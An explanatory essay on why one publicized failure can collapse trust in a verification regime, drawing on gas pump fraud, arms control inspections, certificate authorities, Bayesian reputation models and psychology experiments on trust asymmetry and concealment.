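# How one publicized failure can collapse trust in a verification regime

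## What a verification regime is and what counts as its collapse

A verification regime is the set of people, rules and instruments that check claims so that others can act on the results. An investor buys shares based on audited accounts without seeing the ledgers, and a court convicts a driver on a breath test that no juror could repeat. When a regime's mistake becomes public, the people who depend on it sometimes stop accepting anything it produces, and sometimes keep relying on it after a failure that looks about as bad. Explaining the difference requires a definition of collapse that lets an observer tell whether one has happened.

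### The parts of a regime

A gas pump shows the parts of a verification regime. The station is the checked party, and it claims that when the display reads one gallon, one gallon has gone into the tank. The verifier, in California, is usually a county inspector. The motorist is the relying party, someone who acts on the verifier's result without repeating the check. An inspector who passes a pump records that result by putting a sticker on it, according to the City of San Diego.

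Zev Yaroslavsky's *A measure of good news?* (2012) describes how Los Angeles County inspectors test fuel pumps. They draw five gallons into a measuring tank on a truck and compare the tank with the pump's display. If the error is more than 6 cubic inches, about half of one percent, the county cites the owner. If customers are getting too little, the county shuts the pump down until it is repaired.

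A suspicious motorist could carry a measuring can, but in most regimes the relying party has no such option. Krass, writing about arms control in 1985 for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, thought that most people would never be able to assess monitoring technologies themselves, even with full information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check the safety claims of the leading artificial intelligence developers on behalf of users, insurers, investors and policymakers. These relying parties also could not redo the audit themselves, because much of the evidence is confidential.

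UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists deterrence and confidence-building as purposes of verification alongside catching cheats. Even an imperfect system deters, because a would-be violator can never be certain of going unnoticed, and it gives honest parties a way to show that they are honest. Both benefits depend on relying parties accepting the results. If they stop, cheats have less to fear and the honest station owner's sticker no longer convinces anyone.

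### Misses, false alarms and judgment

In 1998 the regime for inspecting gas pumps in southern California failed. Prosecutors charged four people over a fraud that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Area Gas Pump Survey Shows No Tampering*, involved 140 altered pump meters at 12 stations and cost drivers in four counties about $1 million. The pumps dispensed less gas than they displayed in ordinary use, but they were accurate at one, five and ten gallons. Inspectors routinely test those amounts, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Keeping Tabs on Weights and Measures That Don't Add Up* explained.

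A miss is a failure to detect a real problem, such as when an inspector passes a faulty pump. The opposite error is a false alarm, where an inspector finds a problem that doesn't exist. For example, an inspector with a dented measuring tank might shut down a sound pump.

With an imperfect test, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains this tradeoff for lie-detector screening of American security staff. If the test's accuracy stays fixed, only the threshold for calling someone deceptive can be adjusted, and every adjustment that reduces misses adds false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 employees are spies and that the polygraph is more accurate than it is likely to be in the field. The Vindicator's *Are Polygraphs Lying?*, a newspaper commentary on the study, gives the results for two thresholds.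 The first catches eight spies but also fails about 1,600 loyal employees, while the second fails only 40 loyal employees but catches just two spies. The second threshold spares more than 1,500 loyal employees but lets eight spies pass, and their discovery would not show that any examiner had done the job badly.

Inspectors missed the rigged pumps for a different reason, which was the amounts they measured. The pumps were accurate at five gallons, so a tolerance of one cubic inch instead of six would not have caught them. Pumps with the same circuit boards would have passed in any other county where inspectors drew the same amounts. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several checks that people thought were separate.

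Arms control specialists distinguish monitoring from verification. Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* defines monitoring as gathering data relevant to an obligation, and verification as a judgment, made at the political level, about whether a party is complying. Inspection teams can therefore report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". Governments make that judgment, sometimes with information the inspectors lack, and it can come in degrees. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) describes American compliance findings with caveats such as "likely violation" where the data or the obligation is unclear. UNIDIR uses "verification" more broadly, to include monitoring. The broader sense suits the term "verification regime", since either the monitoring or the judgment can go wrong. Ifft recalls Cold War enforcers who were too ready to interpret earthquakes as nuclear explosions. The seismographs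 may have been working properly, but people misinterpreted the data. With the rigged pumps, the judgment was reasonable but the data were unrepresentative.

The division also shows why a clean result is weaker than it looks. Ifft argues that an international organization may know enough to find a state in breach but still be unable to certify that a state is complying, because inspectors may have missed the relevant site or come at the wrong time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can draw a "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. This conclusion rests on a comprehensive evaluation that found no indication to the contrary, so it is a strong statement about what the search found but a somewhat weaker one about the country itself. UNIDIR warns that a state in breach may exploit this gap by presenting its inspection record as a "clean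 bill of health".

### Collapse is something relying parties do

An exposed failure is an error or breach by the verifier that becomes publicly known. A regime collapses when relying parties stop accepting its results after such a failure. For example, browsers refuse a certificate, courts exclude a test, or a government plans as though the inspectors had never reported. The definition applies whether or not the relying parties are right to stop, and they can keep accepting a regime's results for years after they should have stopped.

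This definition also distinguishes collapse from poor results in opinion polls. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher O'Neill (2002) observed that people who tell pollsters they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations, and are cross when the hospital delays them. She concluded that Britain's supposed crisis of trust was mostly a culture of suspicion. Gas pumps offer a small example of the same pattern. A driver filling his tank told the Los Angeles Times that he would always doubt the honesty of station owners, whatever any survey found. Zev Yaroslavsky reports that complaints about pumps in Los Angeles County rose by about 150 percent in early 2012. The increase reflected a change in the price of gas rather than in the pumps.

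A laboratory result is consistent with this. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators perform several simulated flight tasks at once, with the option of using automation. The aviators' answers to trust questionnaires did not predict how much they used it. The sample is too small to rule out a modest link, and findings about a software aid may not apply to an inspectorate. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of treating a survey score as a measure of reliance.

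Conduct can also mislead. O'Neill concedes that when people have no choice, their actions are poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. The useful evidence comes from relying parties who can refuse to accept a result, or who go to some trouble to get around it, like households that boil their tap water. Browser makers, judges and governments can all refuse, so they are better subjects for study than most motorists.

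Losing trust in the party being checked is different from losing trust in the verification regime. A driver who avoids the 12 rigged stations no longer trusts those sellers, but still relies on the county's inspectors to know which stations to avoid.

### Four scales, and graceful degradation

Relying parties can stop accepting a little or a lot.

| Scale of collapse | What relying parties stop accepting | With gas pumps |
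|---|---|---|
| One result | A single finding | The sticker on one pump |
| One verifier | Everything that one inspector, laboratory or company has certified | Every sticker from Los Angeles County |
| One method | Every result that anyone obtained in a particular way | Every pass that rests on a five-gallon draw, in any county |
| The whole regime | All results, from every verifier and by every method | Official stickers on pumps altogether |

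A verifier, such as a county, may use several methods of testing, and many counties may use the same method. If a regime has only one verifier or only one method, losing it means losing the whole regime.

Graceful degradation means losing only the results that a failure affects, while the rest of the regime stays usable. In the table's terms, the loss stops at the smallest scale that contains the fault. For example, an ordinary fault in one pump doesn't invalidate the stickers on a county's other pumps. Santa Clara County's *Shopper FAQs* explain that inspectors put a pump that overcharges out of service until a licensed agent repairs it, and that a station that fails its inspection is then inspected every year or every six months instead of every two years.

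A graceful loss of trust can still be large enough to cover a whole testing method. The 1998 circuit boards could beat any test that used the standard amounts, so a proportionate response would have been to doubt every pass based on those amounts until someone had tested the pump with a nonstandard amount. Relying parties can also lose more trust than the fault warrants. *The Threat Landscape of PKI*, a paper on the certificate system that secures websites, warns that once trust has suffered a convincing blow, the loss "can exceed the scope of the actual incident". Or they can lose too little trust. If motorists go on accepting passes that the fault has made worthless, the regime survives but is no longer useful to them.

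To keep the loss of trust in proportion to a failure, someone has to show which past results the failure affects and which it does not. This is easy to get wrong. After the arrests, the Los Angeles Times borrowed a certified measuring can and tested pumps at 15 stations in neighboring Ventura County. It found no tampering, and the only pump outside the permitted error dispensed more fuel than it charged for. But the paper drew one gallon at each station, which was one of the amounts the rigged pumps dispensed correctly, so its survey would not have detected them.

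Retained evidence, meaning records kept outside the verifier's control that let someone recheck a past result, makes it easier to limit the damage. A fuel pump inspection leaves very little of it. The inspector drains the fuel back into the station's underground tank afterward, and testing the pump today would not show whether last year's result was right.

Who discloses a failure may also matter. A failure is open if the verifier discloses it, and closed if the verifier conceals it until others find it. The Los Angeles failure was open. Customers sent in tips, undercover inspectors pumped nonstandard amounts and found the shortfall, and the county's head of weights and measures told The Christian Science Monitor how the scheme had been designed to fool his staff.

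### Three cases, and the failures that nobody remembers

Most of the evidence on how collapse happens comes from three cases. One involved DigiNotar, a certificate authority, which is a company that vouches for the identity of websites. In 2011 an attacker used a false google.com certificate from DigiNotar against internet users in Iran. The relying parties were browsers, whose makers can reject every certificate from one issuer at once.

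Police breath-testing devices produce a number that courts accept as evidence of drunk driving. Because many prosecutions rely on the same model of device, a challenge to a single result can turn into a challenge to the method.

Weapons inspectors report on arsenals that states have promised to limit or give up, and other governments rely on those reports. Those governments may disagree about whether the inspectors failed at all, as they did over Iraq in 2003.

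Cases like these are a selected sample. People remember DigiNotar because it collapsed. *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, by Serrano, Hadan and Camp, drew on more than 1,300 instances of failure by certificate authorities and examined 379 of them in detail. Some repeat offenders lost the trust of the companies that decide which authorities a browser or operating system accepts, but others kept it.

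Other regimes have survived more serious failures than the gas pump fraud. In the 1990s the IAEA had to respond to the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in countries that had accepted its comprehensive safeguards. Its inspections had concentrated on the sites that states declared, and these activities were elsewhere. Governments kept the safeguards, and in 1993 the agency began a program to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. That work led in 1997 to a model agreement giving the agency wider legal authority. Gas pump inspection also survived, but with less reform. The company at the center of the fraud agreed to pay $640,000, part of it for training in how to catch such schemes, yet the routine test in Los Angeles County in 2012 was still a five-gallon draw.

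Verifiers that kept their standing after a failure matter because a feature shared by every famous collapse may explain none of them. Suppose every verifier that collapsed had concealed its failure. Concealment still might not be the cause, because other verifiers may have concealed failures and kept their standing. Serrano and colleagues recorded whether the certificate authority had disclosed each incident they studied, which is the kind of data needed to check this. Most fields have no such data. Even careful collections include only failures that came to light. *PKI Incident Reporting Trends (2025)*, for example, covers certificate incidents from 2001 to 2021 but includes only those with reliable public sources. Because successfully concealed failures appear in no collection, concealment probably looks more dangerous to the verifier than it is.

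## How far one exposed failure should change an observer's mind

An exposed failure is evidence about the verifier that made it. Its weight depends on how often good and bad verifiers make that kind of mistake, and on how likely anyone was to discover it. A simple model with invented numbers can show why one mistake casts doubt on years of earlier results and why trust takes long to return.

### One miss and two kinds of inspector

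Suppose every county's gas pump inspectors are either good or bad. Good inspectors miss 1 percent of the cheating stations they examine, and bad ones miss 20 percent. A motorist is 95 percent sure that her county's inspectors are good. Then she learns that they passed a station with rigged pumps.

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a probability in light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds:

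odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the inspectors are good divided by the probability that they are bad, so the motorist starts at 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the inspectors are good, divided by its probability if they are bad. For a miss, that is 0.01/0.20, or 1/20. Multiplying her starting odds by this ratio gives new odds of 19 × 1/20 = 0.95, which is a probability of 0.95/1.95, or about 49 percent.

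One miss has lowered her confidence from near certainty to about 50 percent, even though she never thought good inspectors were perfect. *Reputation and Disclosure in Dynamic Networks* (2025) presents an economic model that includes public audit records and applies the same rule to auditors of high or low quality.

Her new belief also applies to past inspections. Before the news, she expected 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20, or about 2, misses for every 100 cheating stations examined. Now she expects 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 20, or about 11. The old inspections have not changed, but she has reason to think they missed more than five times as many cheating stations as she had supposed. LaPlante (2007) describes a model by the accounting researchers Anne Beyer and Sri Sridhar in which investors reason this way about auditors. They judge an auditor's integrity from all its reports, so a bad audit of one company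 lowers the share prices of the auditor's other clients.

Whether the motorist should stop relying on the stickers depends on her stakes. Suppose that one station in ten cheats and that inspectors raise no false alarms. She would have expected about 460 deserved stickers for every undeserved one before the news, and about 84 afterward. If trusting an undeserved sticker harms her 50 times as much as trusting a deserved one helps her, she should keep relying on them. If it harms her 100 times as much as trusting a deserved one helps her, she should have accepted the stickers before the news and should refuse them now. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026), a model of sellers and buyers, summarizes these stakes in a similar ratio called the buyer's tolerance. Relying parties with similar stakes may therefore all stop at once, although each has only become more doubtful.

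### Why clean results restore trust slowly

To return to 95 percent, the motorist needs evidence that multiplies her odds by 20. Every time inspectors examine a cheating station and no miss comes to light, her odds improve a little. How much they improve depends on *s*, the share of misses that ever surface. The likelihood ratio for one such examination is

(1 − 0.01*s*) / (1 − 0.20*s*)

and the number of examinations she needs is ln 20 divided by the natural logarithm of that ratio, rounded up.

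| Share of misses that surface | Each clean examination multiplies the odds by | Clean examinations needed to regain 95% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.24 | 15 |
| One third | 1.07 | 46 |
| 5% | 1.01 | 314 |

If only 5 percent of misses surface, bad inspectors will get through 99 percent of their examinations of cheating stations without an exposed miss, and good inspectors will get through 99.95 percent. A record with no exposed misses therefore does little to distinguish them. An exposed miss is still as strong evidence against an inspector as it would be if every miss surfaced, because its likelihood ratio is 0.01*s*/0.20*s*, and *s*, the share of misses that surface, cancels out. Much of the asymmetry between losing trust quickly and regaining it slowly is therefore rational when failures seldom surface.

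The middle row is realistic for corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times and that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in a given year. Audits of the honest 90 percent provide no evidence of how often an auditor misses fraud. If an observer can't tell which companies are honest, the 46 clean examinations correspond to roughly 470 audits.

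Planted tests show how often inspectors miss a rigged pump, because whoever rigged it knows whether they caught it. The number of cheats caught doesn't show this, since a county that announces 80 catches may have caught 80 of 81 cheating stations or 80 of 100. Fifteen planted tests in a row without a miss would restore the motorist's confidence, provided the inspectors couldn't tell the tests from ordinary work.

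### Other starting points and other kinds of verifier

If an observer was 99 percent confident in the inspectors, one miss lowers that confidence to 83 percent. If the observer started at 80 percent, it falls to 17 percent. Two reasonable people can therefore read the same news and disagree about whether to keep relying on the inspectors.

High initial confidence may be a mistake. Arcaklioglu and Eksin study public scores, like those on online marketplaces, that record every honest disclosure but only the lies that someone detects. Under their updating rule, a seller who lies about half of its defective phones, and is caught in one of every 20 lies, eventually has an honesty score of about 95 percent. Buyers who know the detection rate can correct for this. A motorist who bases her confidence on how few scandals she has heard of should make the same correction.

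Assuming only two kinds of inspector also exaggerates the drop. Suppose an observer starts out thinking every miss rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, then sees inspectors catch 49 cheating stations in a row. She now expects about 2 misses per 100, as the motorist did. After one miss she expects about 4, compared with the motorist's 11. But she recovers more slowly. Even if every miss surfaces, she needs 50 more catches to return to her earlier estimate, while the motorist needed 15.

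The better model depends on the kind of failure. If inspectors differ mainly in skill or workload, their miss rates will be spread over a range, and one miss should change an observer's mind only a little. If some inspectors take bribes, those inspectors form a separate group with a much higher miss rate, and the two-type model is closer to the truth.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) applies the spread-out version, in which every failure rate starts out equally likely, to software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. To give 99 percent confidence that it would fail in fewer than one emergency in 1,000, the software must get through 4,602 simulated emergencies without a failure. If it fails, engineers remove the fault and test again. The new test must run for 6,634 emergencies without a failure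 if the software failed on the first one, but only 2,033 if it failed on the last, because the earlier successes still count.

This leniency depends on how the regulator phrases the goal. Littlewood and Wright preferred to require a given probability that the software will handle a given number of future demands without failing. With that goal, the test after a failure is always longer than the original one, however late the failure came. They also warned against repeating the original test after each failure, since even unrepaired software would pass eventually. Likewise, a verifier that can retake its accreditation test as often as it likes would eventually pass without improving.

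All these models assume that the true failure rate stays the same. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2009), in *Reputation for Quality*, let a firm's quality change with its investment. In one version, only low-quality firms suffer breakdowns, so a single breakdown destroys a firm's reputation. Avoiding further breakdowns can't restore it unless customers also believe that the firm is investing again. But a firm with a ruined reputation has little to gain from investing, so it may not invest, in which case customers are right not to expect improvement. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a finding that eBay sellers who receive negative feedback become more likely to receive more of it and to leave the site. Similarly, in *The Market for Liars*, a model of auditors, disreputable auditors take bribes because even persistent refusal would not earn them a good name.

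The timing of failures also matters if quality can change, because a cluster suggests a bad period that may still be going on. If quality is fixed, two misses in a row are no worse than two misses years apart. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which two Claude models checked a partner more closely after two adjacent failures than after two separated ones, which is reasonable if partners can change.

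### How someone found the failure

The fall to 49 percent is right only if the miss came to light more or less by chance. Suppose instead that investigators recheck 100 cheating stations that the inspectors had examined, and announce only that they found at least one miss. Bad inspectors would almost certainly have missed at least one in 100, but good inspectors would have had a 63 percent chance of doing the same. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.63, and the motorist's confidence falls only from 95 to 92 percent.

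An observer would learn far more from the total number of misses among the cases checked. One miss in 100 would suggest that the inspectors are very good, while 20 would suggest serious problems. A headline about a single miss is hard to interpret unless it also gives the number of cases someone searched to find it.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a scandal at its client Enron broke in 2001. New auditors, journalists and investors betting on falling share prices then searched its other clients for more fraud. Old frauds at these companies surfaced about three times as often as frauds at companies with other auditors, and Dyck and colleagues used this difference to estimate how many frauds normally stay hidden. They assumed that fraud had been equally common in both groups. Earlier comparisons supported this assumption, finding that Andersen's clients had not had to correct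 their accounts more often than similar companies with other auditors. Much of the difference in exposed frauds came from how hard people were looking, so counting scandals alone would have made Andersen's audits seem much worse than its rivals'.

Failures that surface without a search also tend to be unusually severe. Beyer told LaPlante that a failed audit usually comes to light only when there is a disaster. *Fraud Power Laws* (Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou, 2024) offers one reason why such disasters can be so large. In its model, a manager who gets away with a fraud becomes more confident that the monitor is weak, and the frauds grow steeply. The size of an exposed fraud may therefore reflect how long it ran more than how many other frauds the auditor missed. An observer also shouldn't treat five failed annual audits of one company as five independent misses, because the same trick may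 have worked each time.

### Concealment as separate evidence

A verifier that hides a miss gives observers a second piece of evidence, about its honesty. Suppose that good inspectors who find their own miss conceal it one time in 10, and that bad ones conceal it half the time. If the inspectors disclose the miss, the motorist's confidence that they are good rises from 49 percent to 63 percent, because good inspectors are more likely to disclose. If they conceal the miss and someone else finds out, the motorist's confidence falls to 16 percent.

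Concealment also makes the earlier clean record weaker evidence. The motorist's original 95 percent rested partly on how few failures she had heard about, and she now knows that the inspectors were hiding some.

An exposed miss can be less damaging when observers already suspect concealment. Suppose 5 percent of good inspectors' misses surface, but bad inspectors hide theirs so well that only 1 percent do. An exposed miss is then only four times as likely to come from bad inspectors as from good ones, and the motorist's confidence falls from 95 to 83 percent. But the absence of exposed misses is now only weak evidence that inspectors are good, so she would need 924 clean examinations to get back to 95 percent. Smirnov and Starkov (2022), in *Bad News Turned Good*, find an extreme case with sellers who can censor reviews. If most customers know about the censorship, those customers treat a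 bad review that appears anyway as a good sign.

Economic models disagree about whether concern for reputation makes verifiers more honest. Corona and Randhawa (2018), in *The Value of Confession*, find that better firms admit mistakes more often, because confession brings closer scrutiny, which hurts a bad firm more than a good one. This result depends on an outside evaluator who might catch the mistake anyway. *The Auditor's Slippery Slope* models an auditor that cares only about its reputation, which can lead it to misreport. In *Censorship and Reputation*, the threat of bad news gives firms a strong reason to invest in quality, but they never invest if hiding bad news is easy. An observer should therefore be less confident from the start in a verifier that can easily hide its mistakes.

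### When one failure should hardly matter

If a regime publishes its miss rate in advance and observers believe it, they learn almost nothing new from one miss. An observer who is certain that inspectors miss 1 percent of cheating stations expects 100 misses in every 10,000 examinations of such stations, so hearing about one gives her no reason to change her mind. If she is 99.9 percent sure of that rate, a miss lowers her confidence to 98 percent, and the number of misses she expects per 100 cheating stations rises only from about 1.0 to 1.4.

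That much confidence is hard to earn, because a bad verifier can also publish a low miss rate. Starting from even odds, an observer would need to see 33 planted tests in a row without a miss to become 99.9 percent sure that the verifier is good. If she had to rely on ordinary examinations and only 5 percent of misses surfaced, she would need 724 in a row with no miss surfacing.

A published miss rate also becomes unreliable once a failure reveals a method that others can copy. In 1997, inspectors in southern California might have truthfully said that they missed 1 percent of cheating gas stations. But the circuit boards that prosecutors exposed the next year defeated the five-gallon test every time, so the miss rate for stations that installed them was 100 percent.

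The nuclear regulator in Littlewood and Wright's example likewise would not have accepted software with a known fault, whatever its test results. Software that failed once in 6,636 simulated emergencies would still have met the 99 percent standard, even without a repair.

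## What experiments show about losing trust

The motorist in the previous section applied Bayes' rule exactly, which few people do. Psychologists have measured how much trust people say they lose after bad news, usually by describing an event and asking for a rating. The best-known result is that bad news lowers trust more than good news raises it. Later studies found that how much trust people lose depends heavily on what they already believed and whether those at fault admitted their mistake.

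### The asymmetry principle

The psychologist Paul Slovic published the standard experiment in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993). He and his colleagues gave 103 students 45 hypothetical pieces of news about a nuclear power plant. For each one, the students said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and rated the strength of the effect up to 7. News that people living near the plant were less healthy than average got a 6 or 7 from 50.0 percent of the students, compared with only 18.3 percent for news that they were healthier than average. Slovic used the term "asymmetry principle" for the idea that trust is easier to destroy than to create.

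The strongest good news was that a board of local citizens had the power to close the plant, and 38.4 percent rated this item 6 or 7. A year without problems ranked near the bottom of the good-news items. Falsified records and a cover-up were among the most damaging items.

Slovic reported only these extreme ratings, which could have exaggerated the difference. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes a reanalysis that used every answer. Bad news still changed trust more than good news did, by an average of −4.73 compared with +3.07 on a scale from −7 to +7.

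Some of this asymmetry is rational, since a year without reported failures is weak evidence of good performance when failures seldom surface. Slovic also pointed out that bad news usually arrives as a definite incident, while good performance is hard to see. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, tested this by separating single events from standing policies. In an experiment with about three dozen people, a bad event at a nuclear plant changed trust by 1.55 points and a good event by only 0.83. Bad and good policies changed trust by almost the same amount, 1.68 and 1.69 points.

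An exposed failure is an event, and the asymmetry is large for events. A verifier trying to recover might therefore gain more from a new rule that constrains all its future work than from publicizing one successful inspection. But the participants had no reason to doubt that the policies were real, and people who have just learned of a failure may be less willing to believe an announcement of a new rule.

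The asymmetry has also appeared in a much larger sample. In *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?*, Liang (2026) reports a preregistered online experiment with 1,973 people in China. Some participants read about a street seller who changed his frying oil every day, others read about a restaurant manager who broke food safety rules by reusing old oil, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how much they agreed that most people in society can be trusted. The bad story lowered trust by 0.43 standard deviations and the good one raised it by 0.23. The two stories may not be equally extreme, since changing the oil daily is a small virtue and serving customers old oil could make them ill. Any experiment that compares good news with bad has this problem, because there is no natural unit for measuring how extreme each story is.

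### What people believed beforehand

Most people in the early studies were judging industries they already disliked. Bad news about nuclear power may have had a large effect because it confirmed what they thought. If so, we can learn little from these studies about how people react when a verifier they respect fails.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, examined this possibility with 396 people in Britain, where most of the public opposed genetically modified food. Overall, bad news about the regulation of such food affected trust more than good news did. But respondents with clear views for or against the technology interpreted events to fit those views. Only people in the middle gave bad news more weight in a way that prior attitudes could not explain. The asymmetry is therefore partly real, but smaller than Slovic's figures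 suggest.

Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found something similar in two surveys about the nuclear and food industries. People who initially distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after hearing news about it, whether the news was good or bad. With nuclear power, distrustful people also considered bad news more informative than trusting people did. In the previous section's arithmetic, observers with different starting points ended up with different beliefs but gave the same miss the same weight. If distrustful people also give the miss more weight, one failure will push the two groups further apart.

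White and Eiser's experiment included the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively than nuclear power. The pattern reversed for drug companies, and good news affected trust more than bad, but the reversal came from news about policies. A single bad event still affected trust more than a single good one. A better reputation therefore did not remove the asymmetry for events, which are the kind of news an exposed failure produces.

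Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey people living about 16 kilometers from a nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and they questioned the same people again afterward. Opposition to the local plant and to new ones had grown, but only modestly, and the earlier answers still predicted the later ones well. The survey measured attitudes to nuclear power rather than trust in its inspectors, and respondents may have blamed Soviet reactors rather than reactors in general. Even so, the disaster changed attitudes less than the students' reactions to a line about record keeping would suggest.

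If these results carry over to verifiers, the effect of a failure depends heavily on what people thought of the verifier beforehand. Relying parties who respect a verifier can dismiss one bad result as an exception, but one may be enough to make those who already had doubts stop trusting it. Poortinga and Pidgeon also identified conditions that people considered especially important for trusting the regulation of genetically modified food. One was a test that could detect modified produce, which would let someone check the regulator's claims.

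### Admitting a failure and hiding it

Slovic's list mixed very different kinds of bad news, such as poor record keeping, accidents and lies. Eiser and White wanted to know whether people react differently to different mistakes, so they borrowed a classification from signal detection theory. Applied to judgments about danger, it has four outcomes. A hit is a real danger correctly recognized, and an all-clear is a safe situation correctly called safe. The two errors are a miss, which is a real danger that goes unrecognized, and a false alarm, which is a safe situation called dangerous.

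The experiment also varied whether managers were open or closed about each outcome, which made eight events at a nuclear plant. About 64 people rated how each event would change their trust in the plant's managers, on a scale from −3 to +3. In the open false alarm, managers shut down the plant and warned residents about an incident that turned out to be a faulty warning system. In the closed one, they evacuated employees because of a suspected fire, found that there was none and told nobody outside the plant. In the open miss, managers ignored signs of corrosion in a storage tank, which led to a toxic release, and then admitted in a press statement that ignoring them was wrong.

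| Comparison | Average change in trust | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Open: +0.22 | Closed: −0.80 |
| Response to possible danger | Treated it as real (hits and false alarms): +0.37 | Treated it as safe (misses and all-clears): about −0.96 |
| Accuracy | Right: −0.19 | Wrong: −0.39 |

(Eiser and White's text gives −1.96 for misses and all-clears, but their other averages imply that this is a misprint.)

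The difference between right and wrong judgments was not statistically significant, mainly because an open false alarm, though an error, raised trust more than an open hit did. Even a closed false alarm did not lower trust. Only the closed miss lowered it greatly. The open miss lowered trust much less, despite the toxic release. *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers* (White and Eiser, 2006) reports two experiments with the same eight types of event and describes the same "False Alarm Effect".

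Concealment reduced trust in the experiment, as it did in the earlier Bayesian example, where a hidden miss lowered the motorist's confidence much further than a disclosed one. The benefit of false alarms is harder to apply to verifiers. The managers in the experiment were checking their own plant, so a hit also revealed a real problem there, which could explain why it earned them less trust than a false alarm. An outside inspector who finds a fault in someone else's plant would not have that disadvantage.

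False alarms at the plant also did little harm beyond frightening residents. Eiser and White expected a different result when police shoot someone they have mistaken for a suicide bomber. A breath test that gets a sober driver convicted is more like that case than like a needless evacuation. They also noted that people may forgive one false alarm but not several in a row, which a study of single events could not test.

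Another weakness is that the design has only one example of each type of outcome, so a reader can't separate the effect of openness from the effect of the particular story. A corroded tank and an unnecessary evacuation over a fire differ in many ways besides who was told. White and Eiser obtained similar results with vaccines, computer viruses and new drugs, which makes an accident of wording less likely. But in all these experiments, people were predicting their own reactions to invented events.

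Small studies in this field have misled researchers before. In 2000, Siegrist and Cvetkovich found, with a sample of 90 students, that trust in the authorities shaped people's view of a risk only when they felt they knew little about it. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues repeated the study with 1,070 people and got results that contradicted the original (*Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, 2024). They did not test the asymmetry principle or the effect of openness, so both could still be right. The experiment on open and closed failures needs a replication of that size before anyone treats its numbers as estimates of how much admitting a failure protects trust.

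### From the culprit to the group

Eiser and White also asked people how much they trusted doctors in general, before and after reading about particular doctors. When one doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, trust in that doctor fell considerably. Trust in doctors in general also fell, but less. People seemed to be judging both the doctor and the licensing system.

People are quicker to expect similar failures elsewhere when an algorithm made the mistake than when a person did. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants in total. In one, participants read a news story about a woman in Arkansas who lost 24 of her 56 weekly hours of home care because of a bad calculation. Half read that an algorithm had made the calculation, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm or person doing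 the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. On a scale of 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

Longoni and colleagues traced this to a belief that algorithms are much alike. When they told participants that states used different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common, the difference in reactions to algorithms and people almost disappeared. It also disappeared when the second state's algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. Everyone in the main comparisons read about a failure, so the results show how reactions to algorithms and people differ, but not how much the news itself reduced trust in either.

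Treating similar systems as one group is sometimes correct. If Arkansas and Kentucky had bought the same software, the failure in one would have been good evidence about the other. Telling relying parties that verifiers are independent limits the spread of doubt even if they are not, so the claim needs evidence.

AI agents that rely on teammates face a similar choice between blaming one partner and doubting everyone. *Trust Between AI Agents* measures trust by how much an agent spends to check its teammates. In its experiments, four agents had to assemble a password from four puzzles. Each check cost one coin, and an agent that proposed a wrong password died in the game. After a scripted teammate failed once, in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48 percent of its checks at that teammate's puzzle, compared with 7 percent when it had no memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6 checked more than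 it did with a reliable teammate, but aimed only a quarter of its checks at the one that had failed.

The agents never saw the wrong answer itself, so they had to infer who was responsible from conflicting endorsements or a teammate's death. An agent that is unsure who failed has reason to check everyone, so Opus's response may not be the overreaction it appears to be. The experiment used only ten runs for each pattern of failures, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

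### Known error rates and second checkers

People who use AI chatbots often encounter errors, and many have come to expect them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports a survey about hallucinations, which are false statements that chatbots present as fact. After experiencing them, 49 percent of participants reported no change in trust, 20 percent a minor decrease and 31 percent a significant one. Some in the last group learned that chatbots hallucinate only when the survey showed them an example, and one of them wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". That person was revising a belief about past answers as well as future ones, as the motorist did with old inspections, while people who already expected some errors had less to revise.

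*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* describes a preregistered experiment that measured use rather than stated trust. Its 577 participants could use an AI to produce diagrams and had a material incentive to choose well. The AI made errors in 10, 30 or 50 percent of cases, and people used it less when they saw more errors. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The participants saw repeated errors for themselves, which is different from reading about one failure in the news.

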